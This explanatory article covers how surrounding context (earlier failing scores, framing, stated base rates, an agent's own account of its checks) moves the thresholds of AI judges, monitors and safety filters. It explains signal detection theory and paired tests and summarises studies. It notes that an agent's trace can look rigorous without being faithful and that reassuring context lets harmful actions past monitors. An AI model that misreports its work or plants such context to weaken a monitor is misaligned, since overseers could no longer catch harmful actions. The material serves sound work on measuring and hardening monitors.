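# How surrounding context changes what AI monitors and judges flag

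## What AI monitors read and what a detection threshold is

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. Companies increasingly use them to check other AI systems, mostly because those systems produce answers, code and actions faster than people can review them. A model may score another model's answers, screen users' requests for dangerous content, or decide whether to allow the next step of an AI agent (a model that acts through software, such as by clicking through web pages).

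A model's verdict depends on all the text it receives, not only the answer or code under review. The verdict on the same answer or code can change when the text also includes a low score from an earlier round, a programmer's job title, or a sentence about what will happen if the answer fails. Describing these changes requires a few terms and a little statistics, mostly from the psychology of perception.

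### Judges, monitors and safety filters

A *judge* is a language model that scores, compares or classifies another system's output. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) at the communications company Infobip list several uses of judges in working products: rating outputs for content moderation or further training, deciding whether a draft needs another revision, and arbitrating between agents. Part of their test data comes from a classification system deployed in industry, with human labels that show which verdicts were right.

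A *monitor* is a judge whose task is to flag or block harmful, unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Google has built one, called the user alignment critic, for its Chrome browser, where an agent can carry out tasks on web pages for the user. The critic is a separate model, isolated from untrusted content. According to Google Cloud, it analyses only the metadata of a proposed action, checks the action against the user's original goal, and vetoes it if an attacker's planted instructions have hijacked the agent.

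A *safety filter*, or guardrail, labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe before they pass. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's internal filter, Safety Reasoner. For the video generator Sora 2, it evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out content that might matter, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, this kind of reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. The version OpenAI released for others to use takes two inputs, a written policy and the content to classify, which may be one message or a full chat. An older type of filter learns from thousands of labelled examples and does not use a written policy. With the newer type, a developer can change the rules by editing the policy, but the policy's wording can also affect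 the verdict.

### What reaches the judge besides the item

*Context* is everything the judge reads apart from the item it must judge. A single prompt can contain a lot of it. In one task from *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model audits an assistant's recommendation to a user who wants the best French restaurant in Nashville and sets requirements for budget, food and service. The recommendation is the item to be judged. The context includes the user's request, four candidate restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews and, in some versions, the assistant's account of how it checked each requirement. It also includes the model's instructions, which describe it as an independent quality-control reviewer and warn that the assistant is sometimes wrong.

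That example contains most of the usual kinds of context: instructions, retrieved documents, and the agent's explanation of its own work. In other cases, the instructions take the form of a scoring rubric or a safety policy. The retrieved documents here are the reviews, which a search step found as evidence. Chen and colleagues call the agent's explanation a procedural trace and stress that it need not be a faithful log. It describes careful work, and it can look rigorous whether or not the agent did that work.

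The restaurant task has no metadata or earlier verdicts, but other systems receive plenty of both. A revised draft may be labeled with its attempt number. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI code reviewers receive pull-request titles, descriptions and commit messages along with the code. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, an earlier verdict can reach a model as a tag on a revised text, a label that one stage of a pipeline passes to the next, or the result of the model's own previous round of evaluation.

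The company that runs the monitor writes the instructions, the person whose code is under review writes the pull-request description, and the agent under review writes the explanation. Part of the context therefore comes from the party with the most to gain from a pass. Some designers respond by limiting the context. Anthropic, for instance, shows the classifier that approves its coding agent's actions only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

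*Priming* is a change in verdict that context causes while the judged item stays the same. Shahriar and colleagues treat a detector of insecure code as a function f(C, S) of the context C and the code S, where an ideal detector would depend on S alone. To test for priming, one can compare the verdict under a neutral context C₀ with the verdict under another context C*, keeping S fixed. If f(C*, S) differs from f(C₀, S), the cause is either the context or chance, since many models give varying answers to the same prompt. Context can be *reassuring*, suggesting that the item is harmless, or *alarming*, suggesting that it is harmful.

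Priming is sometimes justified. If a reliable scanner has already found a hole in a piece of code, a reviewer should need less additional evidence to reject it. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention research in which earlier scores helped human raters calibrate noisy judgments. In their own experiment, they drew the earlier scores at random, regardless of the answer's quality, so any influence from the scores is error. In a working system, the scores are not random, and it is harder to say how much weight they deserve.

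### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms for the main kinds of priming come from experiments on people. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked subjects to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. For the question about African countries, the median estimate was 25% in groups that started from 10 and 45% in groups that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

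Tversky and Kahneman called this *anchoring*. People start from an initial value and adjust too little. That value can come from their own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from that result, which became their anchor.

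For AI judges, anchoring means priming by an earlier score, label or verdict. Unlike the wheel, which everybody could see had nothing to do with Africa, an earlier score looks relevant and sometimes is.

*Framing* is priming through the wording of a task or its consequences. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe a later experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which people much preferred a policy described as saving 200 of 600 lives to the same policy described as letting 400 die. Shahriar and colleagues cite a case closer to what an AI judge might meet, in which women given the same advice to examine their breasts were much more likely to take it up if they read about the bad consequences of not doing so than if they read about the benefits of doing so.

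People tend to accept what an automated aid reports instead of checking for themselves. This tendency, called automation bias, is the obvious precedent for worrying about an agent's explanations. Chen and colleagues, reviewing that literature, report that explanations can make people more confident and more reliant on a system without improving their decisions. They also report, from decades of work on human operators, that a decision aid can change how readily an operator raises an alarm without changing how well the operator distinguishes real problems from spurious ones. Whether AI overseers behave the same way has to be tested separately, and a model that shows the same pattern as people may do so for quite different reasons.

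### Hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor's yes-or-no answer has four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful action is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Flagging a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting one through is a correct rejection. The *hit rate* H is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the *false alarm rate* F is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct rejection rate is 1 − F, so H and F fully describe the monitor's yes-or-no performance.

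Neither rate means much alone. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which a person sees 25 familiar faces and says "yes" to all of them. The person may have an excellent memory, or may be a complete amnesiac who says "yes" to every face. Only testing the person on new faces as well can distinguish the two.

Signal detection theory assumes that each item gives an observer some amount of evidence that it is harmful. Harmful items give more on average, but the amounts vary, so some harmful items look mild and some harmless ones look bad. The observer judges an item harmful when the evidence passes a certain level, called the criterion. For a monitor, the criterion is the *detection threshold*, the amount of evidence of a problem it needs before it flags an item.

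Some thresholds are explicit. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. The judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested give scores from 0 to 5, with acceptance at 4.0. A filter that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" also has a threshold, but nobody wrote it down, so one can only infer it from the filter's hits and false alarms.

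The inference goes through z-scores. Take a standard bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then z(p) is the point on it that has a share p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. In words, z turns a percentage into a distance, counted in standard deviations from the average. Two formulas then describe the monitor:

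d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

To see why they work, let the average evidence be 0 for harmless items and d′ for harmful items, and let the threshold be t, all in standard deviations. The share of harmless items above the threshold is F, so z(F) = −t. The share of harmful items above it is H, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels t and leaves d′, the distance between the two averages. Averaging z(H) and z(F) and flipping the sign gives t − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the averages.

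d′ (read "d prime") measures *discrimination*, how well the monitor tells harmful from harmless items wherever its threshold lies. At d′ = 0, it cannot tell them apart. The location of the threshold is given by c, which is 0 when the threshold sits at the midpoint. When c is positive, the monitor needs more evidence and flags less, and when c is negative, it flags more readily. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the reading, so comparing c across papers requires checking the formula each one uses.

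Wixted uses two imaginary participants to show why separating sensitivity from the threshold is useful. One recognises 84% of old faces and wrongly says "old" to 16% of new ones, for 84% correct overall. The other recognises 98% of old faces but says "old" to half of the new ones, for 74% correct. Judged by accuracy, the first has the better memory. But both have a d′ of 2, and they differ only because the second's threshold is one standard deviation lower.

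This separation is clean only if the evidence from harmful and harmless items follows bell curves of equal width. Otherwise, d′ itself changes as the threshold moves. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal width as more doubtful than the assumption of bell curves. If the monitor gives graded scores, AUROC can measure performance without either assumption. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the evidence does follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92.

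### Ten harmful actions in a thousand

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor has a d′ of 2. The formulas can also be solved for H, the share of the bell curve below d′/2 − c, and F, the share below −d′/2 − c. The first three rows of the table differ only in their threshold. In the last row, the threshold is back at the midpoint and d′ is halved.

| d′ | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Harmful actions caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
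|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 8.4 | 157 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0.691 | 0.067 | 6.9 | 66 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 9.3 | 305 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.309 | 6.9 | 305 |

The counts are long-run averages, so some are fractions. Reassuring context that raised the threshold from 0 to +0.5 would let through 1.5 more harmful actions per thousand and cause 91 fewer false alarms. Alarming context that lowered it to −0.5 would catch about one more harmful action but cause 148 more false alarms. Because harmful actions are so rare here, most alarms are false at all of these settings. About one alarm in twenty is real at c = 0, and about one in thirty-four at c = −0.5.

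Accuracy is nearly useless as a guide, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Raising c from 0 to +0.5 increases the monitor's accuracy from about 84% to 93%, but also doubles the number of harmful actions it misses.

The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss does and on who reviews the alarms, so it cannot be read from the table. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who found that they classified the same X-rays differently, partly because their thresholds differed. They were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the positives with a high one. OpenAI similarly runs small classifiers with a high hit rate before Safety Reasoner. The extra false alarms from a low threshold matter little if a more careful check follows. Priming is a problem for either arrangement because a stray sentence in the prompt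 can move the threshold without anyone deciding to move it.

### Direction, threshold and discrimination

For any piece of context, it helps to ask whether it makes the monitor miss more or flag more, and whether it moves the threshold or makes the monitor worse at distinguishing what should be flagged from what shouldn't.

Chen and colleagues describe two opposite effects that an agent's detailed account of its own checking could have on an overseer. The overseer might treat the audit as already done and approve flawed work. Or, because a longer account contains more claims, the overseer might find more that it cannot confirm and reject good work. Both effects are plausible, and only an experiment with both good and bad items can show which one holds for a given model.

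Testing a monitor only on harmful actions can fail to distinguish a moved threshold from lost discrimination, because both can reduce the number it catches by the same amount. In the table, the number caught out of 10 drops from 8.4 to 6.9 whether the threshold is raised with d′ still at 2 or d′ falls to 1. The difference shows up in the false alarms, which number 66 with the raised threshold and 305 with the lost discrimination.

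The remedy depends on whether the threshold has changed or discrimination has worsened. Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually because the inspectors' threshold has changed, and that this finding led to remedies that would have failed had the inspectors become worse at seeing faults. Similarly, they report that instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt change jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. An engineer can in principle correct a monitor's raised threshold by lowering the cut-off or rewording the instructions, but changing the cut-off can't restore lost discrimination.

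A change in c describes a language model's verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the threshold itself moved inside the model. If alarming context made every item, good or bad, look more suspicious by the same amount and the threshold stayed the same, the hits and false alarms would be exactly those of a lowered threshold.

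## How to measure a context effect and tell a moved threshold from lost discrimination

A *paired design* is the cleanest way to test whether a sentence such as "a security team has already checked this action" makes a monitor flag fewer actions. The monitor judges the same actions twice, once with that sentence and once with a neutral one, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. Because both runs use the same actions, a difference in flagging can't be due to one run having harder actions.

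### Building the test

The experimenter first fixes the set of items, so that they stay the same when the context changes. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave ten open-weight models the same 850 requests under 72 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Some of the requests were harmful and others only looked harmful. A fixed set of items does not cover cases where a model judges output it has just written.

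The test set also needs harmless items, because hits alone cannot show whether the threshold moved or discrimination changed. If there are too few harmless items, a judge that flags too readily will look better than it is. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that rates building damage, points out that when a test set contains many unsafe buildings, calling more buildings unsafe can raise accuracy even if discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

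It is hard to change only one piece of context, because an added sentence also makes the prompt longer. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether clinical AI agents treat patients differently by race, sex or insurance. Every version of a case has the same medical facts and a one-line description of the patient with the same grammar and word count. In control versions, the line is identical, names an irrelevant attribute or contains a rare word. If the irrelevant attribute changes as many decisions as race does, race is probably not the cause.

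### The judge's ordinary variation

When a judge is rerun on unchanged inputs, its verdict changes mostly on a minority of items, presumably the borderline ones. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reran two small OpenAI models on 29 comparisons. They changed their verdicts 13% and 14% of the time on average, but the rates were only 4% and 6% for the median comparison, and 46% and 56% for the worst. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two newer judges ten times and found average rates between 2.9% and 7.6%. Those judges gave the same verdict all ten times on at least three-quarters of the items.

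Without knowing this rate, nobody can interpret the share of verdicts that change between two contexts. Bellibatlu and colleagues call it the instability floor. If a monitor flags an item with probability p, two identical calls disagree when one flags and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Now let the probability be p₀ under neutral context and p₁ under the context being tested. One call under each disagrees with probability

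p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The expected flip rate is therefore the average of the two floors plus the square of the effect, so a small effect barely raises it. Suppose reassuring context cuts the chance of a flag from 60% to 40%, which is a serious failure in a monitor. The floor is 48% under either context, and the expected flip rate is 52%. An experimenter who saw those two figures might well conclude that the context had no effect.

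*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied this kind of correction to 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw each item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. One such pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The measure is the judge's agreement across the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on an unchanged prompt. If a judge always answers the same prompt in the same way, the measure equals minus the share of verdicts that rewording changes.

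Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points on factual accuracy, 4.5 on which of two responses people preferred, and 3.4 on which of two passages was more relevant. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy reliably exceeded two points, the threshold for practical importance that the researchers chose after seeing the first judge's results. Much of the coherence loss came from the scale, and it fell to 7.4 points when the ratings were reduced to high or low. A five-point scale has more boundaries between ratings, so a change of wording has more chances to change the verdict. No one independently checked that each pair of instructions called for the same judgment, so some of the loss may be a reasonable response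 to different questions.

Subtracting the noise also makes noisy judges look robust. *JudgeSense* tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection and again through an agent harness, the software that runs a model as an agent. On factual accuracy, the judge's agreement with itself fell from 100% to 91% in the harness, and its agreement across wordings fell from 95.6% to 90%. The measured effect of rewording, which is the gap between those two figures, therefore shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0, even though the judge had become less stable. The paper does not interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. The drop in agreement is also a reason to test a monitor inside the software where it will run, since a result from a direct connection may not hold there.

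### Counting changed verdicts in each direction

A total of changed verdicts leaves out their direction. McNemar's test uses it. Suppose a monitor judges 200 harmful actions once under each context, with these invented results:

| | Flagged with reassuring sentence | Missed with reassuring sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with neutral sentence | 150 | 22 |
| Missed with neutral sentence | 8 | 20 |

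The 170 actions with unchanged verdicts say nothing about direction, so the test drops them. Of the other 30, the monitor lost 22 flags and gained 8. If the context made no difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Thirty tosses split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8 about 1.6% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. With L flags lost and G gained, the usual approximation, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses to compare prompts on the same coding problems, is

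χ² = (L − G)² / (L + G)

Here the test statistic is 196/30, or about 6.5, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The hit rate fell from 86% to 79%. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.065, and someone who did so might report no effect. Pairing therefore makes the test more sensitive as well as fairer.

Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this test needs only one call per item under each context. The test already allows for noise, which changes verdicts equally in both directions. Measuring how much a particular item moved still requires repeated calls. The test can miss a real effect if context makes the monitor stricter on some items and laxer on others in equal measure.

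Very small tests have almost no power to detect a real effect. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared AI and human judges on at most eight audio clips per condition. In some conditions all five disagreements went the same way, but if both directions were equally likely, that would still happen one time in sixteen, which is too often to rule out chance.

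The experimenter then repeats the analysis on harmless actions and combines the two results. Suppose false alarms in the example fell from 20% to 13% while hits fell from 86% to 79%. Then d′ stays at about 1.9 and c rises from −0.12 to +0.16, which indicates a raised threshold. If false alarms had stayed at 20%, d′ would have dropped from 1.92 to 1.65, but c would still have risen by 0.14. A change in c therefore indicates a pure threshold shift only if d′ holds steady. *FearCaut-Qwen* counts a change as a pure threshold shift if c moves by more than 0.10 and d′ by no more than 0.10. A fixed tolerance is convenient, but in a small test d′ can change by more than 0.10 by chance, so the estimate of its change needs an uncertainty interval.

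### Why a thousand calls may not be a thousand observations

If a monitor is called ten times on an easy item, all ten verdicts will probably agree, so the last nine add little information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. For 100 items with ten calls each and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the 1,000 calls carry about as much information as 122 independent ones. To correct for this, *GYROval* adopts a method from earlier statistical work, averaging the answers to each item first and then calculating the uncertainty from the spread of those averages.

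In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten different judge models made so many of the same errors that their votes provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. For one set of 100 response pairs, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual significance cut-off of 1.96. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, below the cut-off.

### Whether signal detection theory fits language models

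All of this assumes that d′ and c are meaningful for a language model. One can check this, because the theory predicts that a change affecting only how readily a judge answers yes should change c but not d′.

Laubrock tested this in *Represented but misread* (November 2026). He asked six open-weight base models, and the assistants their developers made from them through further training (post-training), whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. He scored each text by the difference between the log probabilities of the words for "AI" and "human", rather than using a written answer. These graded scores let him calculate d′ without depending on the model's threshold. He then changed the order of the two options, or added a sentence saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written.

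Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) in 48 of 72 comparisons, always toward "AI", and the shift was reliable in 42 of those. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion had no room to move. The average change in c across all 72 was 1.19. Discrimination (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, but in 28 comparisons the change was larger than chance would readily explain. In the 14 comparisons where neither condition was saturated, c moved reliably in all of them and d′ in three.

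The theory fits approximately. The average drift of 0.14 in d′ is more than *FearCaut-Qwen*'s tolerance, and small changes in discrimination after a change of wording deserve little weight on their own. These models also did poorly at the task, often scoring at or below chance, and the result might differ for a monitor that performs well.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment covers safety decisions more directly, although it measures whether models refuse requests, not whether monitors flag them. They counted refusing a harmful request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Excluding variation explained by other factors, the type of system prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c and 8% in d′. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. The three frontier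 models among them were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. More explicit instructions made models refuse more but did not reliably make them better at telling harmful requests from safe ones.

### How far a stated base rate should move a judge

A sentence about how common AI texts are is legitimate evidence, and unlike most context it comes with a correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is AI-written equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

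log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence

If 20% of texts are AI-written, the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. At 80% they are 4 to 1. The evidence in the text is the same in both cases and cancels when one subtracts, which leaves

ln 4 − ln(1/4) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The log-odds that a text is AI-written should shift by this amount for every text, whatever its contents. A text with no evidence either way goes from a 20% to an 80% chance of being AI-written, and one whose features are three times as common in AI writing as in human writing goes from 43% to 92%.

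Laubrock found that the base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, or 6% to 51% of the ideal. Each model shifted by nearly the same amount for every text. People in similar experiments also tend to adjust too little. Five of the six post-trained models shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. At the top of that range, the sentence multiplies the odds by about 56,000, when the ideal is 16. The exception, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by 1.21 nats, about the same as its base model.

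The excess depends partly on wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 5.61 nats instead of 10.65. Post-trained models also give more extreme scores in general. Relative to the spread of each model's own scores, the increase was smaller and did not appear in every model. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the sentence less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer. The shifts in these models varied a lot from text to text, which a pure change of threshold would not produce.

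Companies build monitors from post-trained models. If these results carry over to those monitors, a true and relevant remark that attacks are rare could raise a monitor's threshold much further than the remark justifies.

### Why sampling temperature is not a threshold control

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The model gives each candidate word a score z and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a higher temperature T makes unlikely words more common. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, March 2026) tested whether changing the temperature adjusts the threshold. It ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all, and used the probability a model gave to its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right.

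AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 from the lowest to the highest temperature, and the criterion moved as well. If temperature had only moved the threshold, AUROC would have changed by at most 0.016. The models had not become more knowledgeable, since one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% over the same range. Temperature changes which answers the model gives, so the answers being judged change along with the judge's settings.

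A monitor judging a frozen item avoids that problem, but raising its temperature makes its sampled verdicts discriminate less well. For a one-word verdict, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds. A 90% chance of a flag becomes 75% and a 10% chance becomes 25%, so hits fall and false alarms rise.

Cacioli also found that the evidence for right answers varied more than the evidence for wrong ones in every condition. d′ assumes that both follow bell curves of equal width, so this finding is a reason to prefer graded scores and AUROC. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, instead gives each question an evidence score and plots how often the model says yes at each score. The steepness of the curve measures discrimination, and the score at which the model switches from mostly saying no to mostly saying yes measures the threshold.

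### Judges that cannot move and judges that never do

A monitor that already flags 98% of items has little room to flag more when alarming context is added, and it may look immune for that reason alone. Saturation can also look like lost discrimination. For example, a monitor might flag all 100 harmful actions in a test under both contexts, while alarming context raises its false alarms from 10 in 100 to 30. A hit rate of 100% has an infinite z-score, so analysts usually add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total. With that correction, d′ falls from 3.8 to 3.1. The monitor may be no worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, because its hit rate would also have risen if it had not already been at 100%. Using harder items, where the monitor catches perhaps half to four-fifths of the harmful ones, avoids the problem. So does using a graded score, which can keep changing after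 the one-word verdict has stopped.

A judge can also pass every priming test because nothing affects its verdicts, as with a filter that labels everything safe. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) therefore measures both *invariance*, how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and *sensitivity*, how often it changes after an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. Chen and colleagues prove that neither score limits the other, so even perfect invariance does not show that a judge notices relevant changes.

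Seven judges were tested on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others made the claim broader or more certain, such as by extending it to another domain or deleting a "may". Three people who didn't know which version had been edited decided whether each edit made the claim go further. On average, the judges scored 0.945 for invariance to the first kind of edit and 0.319 for sensitivity to the second. They changed their verdicts after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "most", but after only 21% of edits that removed a hedge.

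Some of the unchanged verdicts may be defensible, because a claim can become slightly stronger without crossing the line between acceptable and overstated. The study collected graded scores and applied its own cut-offs to compare judges at similar levels of invariance. Otherwise, a judge with a more sensitive cut-off would look better merely because its verdicts changed more often.

In an early batch, a model had padded sentences with supposedly neutral phrases such as "as is well known", but for about two-thirds of the 46 items, most of their human readers said the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. An experimenter who adds a "neutral" sentence to a monitor's prompt can make the same mistake, and the comparison then measures the difference between two kinds of priming.

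## Earlier scores and labels left in the judge's context

### How an old verdict reaches the judge

In a revision loop, one model writes a draft and a judge scores it. If the score falls below a pass mark, the writer revises the draft, and the judge may score the new version with a record of the last attempt in its prompt. Drafts that pass leave the loop, so any earlier score the judge sees is a failing one, given to a different version of the text.

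In a pipeline with several stages, an earlier stage can pass its verdict to the judge through wording alone, without a score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) tests hiring systems in which a model summarises a résumé, partly in evaluative terms, before a judge scores the candidate. The study put different names on the same résumé, and the evaluative wording sometimes changed a lot with the name. In the tenth of cases where it changed most, the candidate's scores differed by at least two points 33.9% of the time when the judge read only the evaluative part. This fell to 15.2% when the judge also read the factual parts, still about twice the 7.2% for judges that read the original résumé.

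A judge can also anchor on its own scores. When a prompt asks for scores on several qualities, the model can see its earlier scores as it writes the later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that later scores were much higher when an earlier score was above 5 than when it was 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's coherence ratings also agreed less with experts' ratings when coherence came later in the list. However, the earlier scores were not assigned at random, and some of the link between scores is legitimate because a well-written text tends to be good in several ways.

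Developers sometimes add an earlier score on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing the judge a scored answer to a different question of the same type so that it uses the scale more consistently.

### Twenty answers with and without a failing score

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the largest controlled test of the revision loop. Eight models scored 20 fixed answers, five for each of four tasks: summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the answers to be competent but unexceptional, and the researchers replaced any that were uniformly excellent or poor.

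Each judge scored each answer under three conditions. The first, the baseline, contained the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added a notice that the answer was a revision. The third, the "anchored" condition, added that notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score chosen at random between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4.0. Each judge was called 100 times per answer and condition at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 attempted calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the anchored condition with the baseline.

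| Judge | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
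| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight judges became harsher, although the change for Llama-3.3-70B was tiny. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. The intervals come from resampling the 20 tasks, not the individual calls. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied a lot between tasks. Within the Llama family, the effect did not grow or shrink steadily with model size. All eight models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

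The change in average score is a poor guide to the change in acceptance rate. Gemma's average fell by 0.072, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.74 percentage points, presumably because many of its scores were close to 4.0. DeepSeek-R1's average fell nearly four times as far, yet its acceptance rate fell less. When an answer is revised and judged again until it passes, a lower acceptance rate means more rounds. If a revised answer would pass 60% of the time without the record, a 22-point drop cuts that to 38%. The average number of judgments needed to pass then rises from 1.7 to 2.6, assuming revisions don't improve the answer's chances.

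The effect was weak for code review, where scores fell by 0.047 on average, compared with 0.282 for creative writing, 0.322 for summarisation and 0.338 for factual questions. Code may give a judge more to check for itself, but the study did not test this, and it used only five pieces of code. The result also doesn't show how reassuring labels on code, such as "marked SAFE", affect a judge.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and task with a baseline average between 3.0 and 4.5. The average drop over all 60 was 0.227. These scores had room to rise, so the drop can't be explained only by decent answers starting near the top of the scale.

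The study used only low prior scores, because it modelled a loop that only failing drafts re-enter. It therefore shows that low scores can make a judge too harsh, but it did not test whether high ones would make a judge too lenient. The set also has no known-bad answers, so the results cannot show whether the judge shifted its threshold or became worse at telling good answers from bad.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The anchored prompt included an attempt number too, and "attempt 4" suggests three earlier failures even without a score. A cleaner control would replace only the score with an irrelevant number.

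### Whether the size of the old score matters

If judges anchor as people do, an old score of 1.0 should pull a new score down further than an old score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing answer, which they chose because it showed a strong effect. OpenAI's interface reports the probability of each candidate token (a word or piece of a word), so they could see how likely the model was to begin its score with each digit.

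Under the baseline prompt, the probability was 92.6% for "5" and 7.4% for "4". With the anchored metadata, the probability of "4" rose to practically 100% whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, so the size of the old score apparently didn't matter on this answer. The revision notice alone lowered the average score from 5.00 to 4.80, while the full metadata lowered it to 4.36.

Very little evidence supports this pattern. The researchers repeated the probe on three Llama models, and only the smallest partly reproduced the pattern. Its average score fell by 0.12 points. The metadata barely affected the two larger models' scores, so the fact that the size of the old score made no difference to them is uninformative.

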